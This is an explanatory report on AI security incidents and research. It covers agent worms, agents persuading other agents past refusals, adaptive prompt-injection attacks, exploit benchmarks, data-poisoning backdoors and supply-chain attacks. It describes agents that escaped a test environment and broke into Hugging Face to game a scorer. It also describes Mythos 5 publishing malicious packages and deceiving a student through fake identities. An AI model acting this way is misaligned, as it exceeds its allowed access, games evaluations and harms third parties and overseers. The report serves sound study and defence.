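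A trial counted as a success only if the steps entered the file, the command ran after a restart and the agent then passed the steps on during routine conversation. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, each allowing up to three attempts of eight turns. The rate ranged from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The infected agent succeeded most often, in 82% of trials, when it recommended a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. A web page worked in 51% of trials and a direct message in 55%.

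Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, break lasting spread down into three events that must happen in order:

$$W(f) \prec R(f) \prec A$$

In this attack, an agent writes the attacker's text to a file, later reads that file back into its model's input, and then takes a risky action, such as messaging other agents. A defender can stop the attack at any step, for instance by barring an agent from reading back text that came from a stranger while it can still act on it. Zha and Wang got injected instructions to spread across three hops between different agent programs, with no human help after the start. They report compliance with those instructions only as "high" or "lower", so their experiment shows that such spread is possible but not how likely it is.

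The malicious text must also still work after agents pass it on. Agents summarise and reword messages, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests this could weaken a coordinator's order into a peer's suggestion. In chains of up to five hops, attacks travelled 3.0 hops on average when sent as direct messages, 4.1 through web pages and 4.8 through add-ons. Web pages and add-ons carried attacks further because agents passed on a link or package name, so the contents stayed the same.

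An outbreak also needs enough contacts. Suppose each infected agent meets $k$ others per round and infects each with probability $s$, while owners clean up a share $\gamma$ of the infected agents. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the infection keeps spreading if

$$ks > \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

If owners clean up half the infected agents each round, the worm persists only if $ks$ is greater than 1. With five contacts and Kimi-K2.5's 40% success rate, $ks$ is 2 and the worm persists. With one contact and the average success rate of 63%, $ks$ is 0.63 and it dies out. The five contacts are an assumption. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs, because other messages would compete for an agent's attention and people might notice odd requests.

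OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped the worm. It ran agents' tools in a sandbox that discarded file changes after each session, and with it on, no stage of the attack succeeded. Blocking the attacker's commands was less effective, because agents still stored the instructions and passed them on. Written warnings in the instruction files cut the success rate from 65% to 37% at best, since the model then had a warning and an attacker's order in the same trusted file. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, none had the sandbox switched on, but most were templates or backups, so they are weak evidence about how people run the program.

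### Agents that persuade other agents

Agents can also push each other into harmful acts without a worm or a hidden instruction. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes tests in a simulated company. In one, an agent called the Author drafted social media posts from technical documents, and another called the Reviewer checked them. A user asked for a post that would include login credentials. The Reviewer refused, calling it a security risk. The Author replied that management had approved the post, that the agents could not overrule business decisions and that failure would cost the company money. The Reviewer gave in, and the pair got the password past the company's data filter.

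In another test, a lead agent asked an assistant agent for a document from the company's internal wiki. The assistant said it had no access. The lead agent pressured it to keep trying, and the assistant broke into the wiki.

Irregular says that its tests involved no adversarial prompting. This fits the wiki case better than the social media one, where the user was malicious, although nobody told the Author to argue with the Reviewer. The agents' instructions did encourage persistence, using the kind of phrases developers commonly use to get more tasks finished. In its summary, Irregular reports only that offensive behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs", so the tests show that one agent can pressure another into dropping its objection, but not how often this happens.

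A better-known trial had a different result. In March 2026, CodeWall, a company that sells automated security tests, published *AI vs AI*, an account of how its agent attacked the hiring company Jack & Jill. Job seekers there talk to a voice agent called Jack, and employers to one called Jill. According to CodeWall, its agent needed less than an hour to combine four software bugs to take over any employer's account, which it demonstrated on CodeWall's own. The bugs included a test login left on in the live product and a failure to check who owned an email domain. The agent didn't need to deceive Jack or Jill to exploit any of them.

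CodeWall's agent then generated a synthetic voice and spoke to Jack for 28 rounds. It posed as a journalist, asked about Jack's instructions, and pretended to be Donald Trump, claiming to have bought the company and demanding all its data. Jack called the caller "Mr. President" but refused. A person had ordered the attack, but the agent chose the method. According to *Jack & Jill went up the hill* (2026), a CIO.com news report, CodeWall's chief executive, Paul Price, said the agent's only instruction was to hack the target and he had not known it could speak.

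The trial is therefore evidence that an AI can break into an AI company's ordinary software. It is much weaker evidence about how well Jack's defences work. If each of the 28 rounds had a 10% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all of them failed. The details come from CodeWall, which ends its post with an invitation to potential customers but credits Jack & Jill with fixing the bugs within an hour of hearing about them.

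### Defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using programs that proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the best candidates. Most of the defences failed on more than 90% of test items. In earlier tests with fixed or weak attacks, the reported attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero.

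Two of the defences change the prompt, either by marking off the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the outside material. Known injections had succeeded against them in as few as 1% of cases, but injections adapted to the defence succeeded in more than 95%. Against Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence that *Claudini*'s agents also defeated, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected group of tasks, human contestants collectively beat the defences every time, while the automated search beat them 69% of the time.

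These attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, could see how confident the detector was. A real attacker might lack these advantages. The results show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not how much effort that would take against a live product that limits attempts.

Companies have since made their models harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gray Swan competition, in which 464 contestants attacked 13 models. They succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

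OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company used this attacker to make GPT-5.6 highly resistant to prompt injection. The attacker had less practice with images and other non-text inputs, and with attacks that unfold over several turns. Its limited practice with images matters for any agent that reads signs through a camera.

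Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether the low rates meant that the problem was nearly solved. They built 100 tasks in which an agent uses tools for a user, and gave the attackers an unrelated goal for each. In one, the user books a chemistry lesson, and the attacker tries to make the agent record a set of blood pressure readings. Eight teams of two agents wrote injections for every task, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent had 20 tries, for a maximum of 320 per task. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, they got these results:

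| Target model | Tasks hijacked within 150 tries | Tasks hijacked within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These figures are consistent with a success rate below 1% per attempt. If every try had the same independent chance of success, 34% within 320 tries would mean about 0.13% per try. The attacks were also new, whereas the low success rates for the competition's attacks came from reusing old ones.

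The attacker's ability made a large difference: three weaker Gemini models failed to hijack Gemini 4 Argon on any task within 150 tries, while Argon hijacked another copy of itself on 13% of tasks. Argon was better at making the attacker's request look like a step the user's task required, much as the fake rule about deleting a file did. This supports a version of Hagendorff and colleagues' worry about more capable attackers, but the newer Gemini models in the table also resisted far better than the older ones.

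Kurakin and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers harmless goals, so that they could measure whether a model follows instructions from the right source without help from its training to refuse dangerous acts. A model might therefore resist harmful injections more often than it resisted these. But a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack. Ransomware, for example, lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals, and each of those steps is routine on its own.

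The main tests also left out the defences that Google places around its models. In a smaller trial with those defences on, agents running GLM-5.3 hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash on six of 80 tasks, with 25 tries at each. In the main tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded about 89% of the time within 150 tries. The tasks, goals and number of tries all differed, so the defences can't be assumed to explain the whole gap. Kurakin and colleagues still recommend several layers of protection, because even their most resistant model was hijacked on a third of the tasks.

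## Can AI agents break into the computers that run other AI systems?

Yes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They went through the ordinary software around the models, so they didn't have to manipulate any model.

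### What an AI system inherits from ordinary software

An AI model is a file of numbers that a program has to load. That program needs an operating system, a web server to receive requests, databases, a login system and many software packages that other people wrote. A mistake in any of these can let an attacker in, as the login bugs at Jack & Jill did.

AI companies also open large numbers of files that strangers send them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies the systems that process uploaded datasets as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". The software that reads a dataset can contain flaws, and some dataset formats allow files to include their own code.

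A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. Many vulnerabilities only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine is difficult even for experts.

A break-in usually has four stages. Suppose the hospital robot's planner runs in its maker's cloud, and customers can upload floor plans there:

1. **Entry.** The attacker uploads a malformed floor plan, and a flaw in the program that reads it lets the attacker run commands on that server.
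2. **Wider privileges.** The floor-plan program has few permissions, so the attacker uses a second flaw to take over the whole machine.
3. **Stolen credentials.** The machine holds passwords and access tokens for reaching other machines, and the attacker copies them.
4. **Movement to other machines.** The attacker logs in elsewhere with the stolen credentials, and eventually reaches the server that runs the planner.

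The attacker can then rewrite the planner's instructions or replace its model. A defender can interrupt the attack at any stage. For example, if the floor-plan server holds no credentials for the planner's server, an attacker who takes over the floor-plan server gains much less.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can write exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities from widely used software. For each one, an agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then run unauthorized code on a separate target machine. As proof, it must retrieve a secret string that it cannot reach any other way. Another AI agent checks that the first agent used the assigned flaw instead of an easier one.

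Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April 2026, solved the most tasks of the seven models. It solved 157 (17%), with one attempt and two hours for each task. GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), GPT-5.4 solved 54, and the other four solved at most 15 each.

In these runs, the researchers had switched off several standard defences. One places the parts of a program at random positions in memory, so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Another puts a secret value in memory that changes if somebody overwrites the data around it. When the researchers switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, most of the exploits failed:

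| Type of software | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium browsers | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

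The defences cut Mythos Preview's total by 71% and GPT-5.5's by about 83%. Most computers run with such defences on, so the reduced totals are closer to what an attacker could expect.

In other ways, the scores understate the danger. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but the scores exclude cases in which the agent used a flaw other than the assigned one. A real intruder could use any flaw that worked. Mythos Preview also kept solving more tasks when it had six hours for each.

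The test covers only part of a break-in, because the agent starts with a known flaw and doesn't have to steal credentials or move through a network. The researchers also ran the test with the companies' safety filters off. When they turned on OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and the agent made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. This is good evidence that the filters stop a customer who openly asks for an exploit. They don't stop someone who runs an open model on their own computers, although the open model in this test, GLM-5.1, solved only four tasks.

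### How large was the Mythos jump?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, supports the claim about exploiting them. It combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were using results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

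It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that would search their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited open-source tool for transferring data, found one minor vulnerability in Mythos Preview's results.

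People also had to check what the models found. About 30% of the flaws that Mythos and two other models reported to the security company Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The share fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. False alarms probably create more work for defenders than for attackers. A defender has to investigate each report before changing important software, while an attacker can try the supposed flaw and risk being noticed.

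Later models have done better. Epoch AI reports that Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7% of runs in Irregular's test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's own trials of ExploitGym, 700 of the 898 tasks had each been solved by at least one model by the summer. That total combines many attempts by many models, so it isn't comparable with the 157 tasks that Mythos Preview solved with one attempt at each. It is also 78% of the tasks, although the researchers who built the test had estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws were exploitable. Either their estimate was too low or models solved some of the tasks by exploiting other flaws.

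The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview completed one range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it by June. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news article from 1 December, reports that two AI models have solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI had not planted a flaw in it, so the models had to find their own way in.

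In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February 2026, the institute had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI was using to measure the hacking ability of an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was taking the same test. Both models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. From 8 July, some of the agents left their test environment and reached the internet, where they inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their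 tasks.

On 10 July, an agent found access tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. It confirmed that the tokens allowed changes to the accounts, then shared them with other agents through an improvised message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to exploit the software that would process it. Hugging Face's server opened the dataset and returned some of its own private files, including credentials. That afternoon, agents used another flaw in the same software to run commands on a server for the first time. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers.

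An agent on one of these servers gained full control of the underlying machine. Shortly before midnight, it read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that work together). It used the credential to get administrator-level access to one cluster, but could only read information there. Early on 12 July, less than 13 hours after running their first command, agents also created a program in a second cluster that had control over its host machine.

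By 13 July, the agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and staff messaging. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including material from another hacking test. They also changed one private repository and submitted the change as a draft, but it never reached a live product.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, partly with the help of AI. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing its credentials. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had broken in. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or apps, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. But the agents had tokens that allowed changes to users' accounts, so an intruder who wanted to replace a model that others use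 might have been able to.

OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it found evidence that its own agents might be responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to suspicious activity by agents in the test, but that they decided not to stop it. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and, in a separate attack, replaced a software image.

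### Why the agents did it

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to join in.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request and reached a somewhat different conclusion. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept those answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood Research,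 calls the attack an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack.

The damage to Hugging Face was the same either way, but the agents' goal matters for preventing similar attacks. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI might have prevented the attack by making sure none were available online, but that would not have stopped agents that were trying to study the scorer.

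Training had probably made such behaviour more likely. In some earlier exercises, the agents' intended tools were missing or broken. Some agents probed the surrounding system for another way to finish, and received a reward when it worked. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

### What the break-in proves

The break-in is much stronger evidence of ability than ExploitGym. Nobody told the agents about a flaw in Hugging Face's software, and they faced the defences of a live business. They found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and went through all four stages of a break-in without a person directing them.

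The agents' methods were not all new. They began with access tokens that were already public. Elastic, which sells intrusion-detection software, says the path from a malicious file to stolen credentials and then to other machines is familiar, and it lists existing detection rules for each stage. Elastic drew up that list after the attack, so it does not prove that the rules would have caught the agents in time.

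The number of agents and their cooperation were more unusual. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of getting through any one of the four stages. If they work separately, one agent has to get through all four, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01^4)^{700} \approx 0.000007$$

or about one in 140,000. If they share everything, the first agent to get through a stage opens it for the rest, and the chance that the group completes all four stages is

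$$\left(1-(1-0.01)^{700}\right)^4 \approx 0.996$$

or more than 99%. These numbers are invented, and real agents don't have equal and independent chances. But the calculation shows why shared credentials and techniques can make a group far more dangerous than its average member. An outside attacker would have to pay for all those agents, and OpenAI had let some of its agents work for much longer than its commercial products allow.

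GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part in the attack than the unreleased research model. Running with reduced safeguards, one of its agents reproduced an exploit that another agent had developed, ran code on a different Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials. The agent then tried to use them to read information about the wider cluster, but ordinary permission limits blocked it because the credentials covered only one machine.

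The break-in is weaker evidence about how often agents will attack someone unasked. These agents had been told to write exploits, though nobody had told them to use any against Hugging Face. A hospital's scheduling agent isn't asked to write exploits, and it normally has safeguards that these agents lacked.

OpenAI later built a test to measure how often models attack systems outside their task while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving models the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get could cut the rate of these attacks more than a hundredfold. The company also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

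A hundredfold cut is large, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If one run in ten had attacked outside systems before, one in 1,000 would still do so afterwards. OpenAI was also testing its own product, on a problem it already knew about. And the result applies only to agents whose owners keep the safeguards in place, and a criminal would instead write a harness that encourages attacks.

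Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, have reached real systems during tests. In most cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one research model, though these cases do not show how common it is in everyday use.

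### What attackers are doing with AI

People who deliberately use AI to break into computers have mostly relied on cheaper models and known weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, published an assessment of such attacks on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September. Attackers were running agent software that security testers had designed to find weaknesses, using either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

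The NCSC found that these agents exploited familiar weaknesses, using tools that a typical attacker could already get. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. An agent could now find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years. One tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

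The agents also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so they are easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. The NCSC also says that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Such practice could have prevented several steps of the Hugging Face break-in, such as the use of exposed tokens, but a company can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

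A week later, after the two models had solved AISI's hardest range, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its tone is different from that of the November assessment, but the two are consistent. The November assessment described the attacks that organisations were reporting, while the new test showed what the strongest models can do. Criminals may later get models of similar ability, so "not novel" is a poor guide to future attacks. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

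## Can an AI system be corrupted before it is delivered?

Yes. Researchers have given language models a hidden fault by adding just 250 documents to their training data. In 2026, attackers put password-stealing code into a popular package for AI software and into hundreds of add-ons for AI agents. AI agents also attacked the supply chain during hacking tests, although nobody had told them to target real software.

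### The links in the chain

The maker of the hospital robot might start with an open model that another company trained on text from the public web. It might then fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and run it with hundreds of software packages that strangers wrote. After delivery, the robot keeps receiving updates. An attacker needs to corrupt only one of these models, datasets, packages or updates, and the hospital can inspect few of them.

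| Link | What an attacker must control | What the victim might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the web pages or examples that a developer collects | Nothing until the trigger appears |
| Weights | The training process, or a copy of the model that others download | Little in ordinary tests |
| Model file | An account that can upload files, or a convincing imitation of one | Unusual network traffic, if the file runs hidden code |
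| Software package | A maintainer's publishing credentials, or an unclaimed package name | Crashes, odd traffic, misuse of stolen passwords |
| Agent add-on | An account on the marketplace | A strange set-up step, or nothing if the add-on also works as promised |
| Update | The update server, its signing key or a store that keeps copies | Often nothing, because the update has a trusted name |

A developer can publish a file's fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. A matching fingerprint shows that the customer has the file the developer released, but it doesn't show whether the developer's training data was clean.

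Some model file formats can include code that runs when a program loads the model, so an attacker can run malicious code without changing the model's behaviour. Datasets carry the same risk, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to a model's training data to change what the model learns. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

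Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer poisoned documents are enough. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

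The attack worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents, but failed with 100. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down, and with 250 documents the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its data. As developers collect more text, attackers get more places to plant documents without needing to plant more of them.

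The planted behaviour was mild. If a robot's planner started producing gibberish, the robot would probably stop working, but the attacker would not control it. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release, or whether 250 documents would be enough to plant more complex behaviour. Their largest model was also small compared with commercial ones.

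In a more dangerous attack, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data so that Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This kind of data would be harder for an attacker to reach because developers don't simply collect it from the web, but a contractor who writes training examples might be able to poison it.

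Training on clean text after the poisoning helps. In a test with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, this training slowly lowered the share of triggered answers that changed language. But the share fell at different speeds in the three cases the researchers examined, so a developer can't tell from them how much clean training would be enough.

### When dilution makes poison stronger

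Adding clean examples to the training data can also make a backdoor appear. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had continued for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

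The longer training does not explain the change. When trained on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps, the model still never used German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple regression. Suppose the model attributes the German partly to the task of continuing lists, with strength $a$, and partly to the name Michael, with strength $b$. Every poisoned example contains both, so the examples show only that

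$$a+b=1$$

Many pairs of values fit this equation, and training on the poisoned lists alone tends to favour the task. The model then links German to number lists, and nobody notices when they ask it for a short story. The clean examples contain the task without Michael and without any influence from the German instruction, which adds a second equation:

$$a=0, \quad \text{so} \quad b=1$$

The model now links German to the name, which can appear in any conversation.

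This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' findings. Nearly all the text in their experiments lacked the trigger, so their models always had clean examples for comparison. Clarke and colleagues also found that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is.

The number lists would be of limited use to an attacker, because such unrelated data passes on a trait only between copies of the same model. But the effect also appeared in other settings. In one, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on simple tasks under a prompt telling it to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as before training. When a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. The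 rate did not rise under an ordinary prompt.

A developer who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful when combined with the rest of the training data.

Extra safety training can leave a similar gap. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave more widely. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, after which it gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time in the standard test. But when they added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training data, the model still showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight test questions.

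Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that an AI had written training data that misaligned another model.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' AI models through a single interface. The added code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to the attackers. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and reports that the package is usually downloaded about 3.4 million times a day.

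The attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in the automated system that builds and releases their package. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, in which an attacker abused Trivy's own automated processes. According to Snyk, that compromise gave TeamPCP the LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials. LiteLLM's developers are slightly more cautious, writing in their *Security Update* (2026) that they "believe" the compromise began with Trivy.

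The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC according to LiteLLM, but about three hours according to Snyk. The security company Integrity360 (2026) dates the discovery to 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload, which fits Snyk's figure better. If downloads were spread evenly over the day, there would have been about 94,000 in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours. The number of victims was probably much lower, because many programs install a particular older version and some computers download the same package repeatedly.

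Integrity360 reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack because of a mistake in the malware, which kept starting new copies of itself until their system crashed. Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers left that code unchanged and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM later reported that its staff and an outside reviewer had found no signs of compromise in the last 20 versions.

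Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because the image specified exact package versions instead of taking the newest. But this protection can delay security fixes. A company that waits a day to see whether a new version is safe also waits a day for any fix in it, and the NCSC advises installing fixes within hours.

### Malicious add-ons for agents

Corrupting an agent's add-ons can be even easier, because the attacker may not have to steal credentials first. According to The Hacker News (2026), the problem arises because ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, is open by default and lets anyone upload an add-on.

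In early February 2026, Koi (2026), a company that sells tools for screening such software, checked all 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Of those, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 add-ons, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824 (about 8%). Antiy, another security company, reported a total of at least 1,184 in *ClawHavoc* (2026). Both companies counted add-ons rather than victims, and they counted at different times.

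Most of the add-ons were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and automatic updaters. Their instructions required the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. This requirement might have made an alert user suspicious. Two add-ons were harder to spot because the malicious code was hidden among hundreds of lines that performed the advertised function. An add-on presented as a weather tool sent the agent's stored credentials to a stranger.

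An add-on can also use whatever access the agent already has. Unit 42 (2026), a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that an attacker can therefore act through the agent's logged-in accounts without needing a conventional software exploit. If the agent could steer a robot, a malicious add-on might be able to steer it too.

### AI agents that attack the supply chain

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's set-up instructions, which told new staff to install a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the real public index of Python packages, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.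 One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to reach more of the company's systems.

Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, without realising that a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The incident is strong evidence that a model can carry out a supply-chain attack from start to finish, but weaker evidence that a model would knowingly attack a real company.

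AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers tests from late July 2026, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' hacking classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network. It searched the internet for terms from the simulation and found a real but unrelated open-source project. As Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*, the agent wrongly expected the simulated network to install the project's next update automatically. It offered the project a plausible bug fix with malware hidden inside, and used a second invented identity to vouch for the fix.

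SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) credits Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, with raising the alarm. Demir ran the code in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to it, and warned the project's maintainer. The agent argued back from both accounts. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion, but the maintainer rejected the code.

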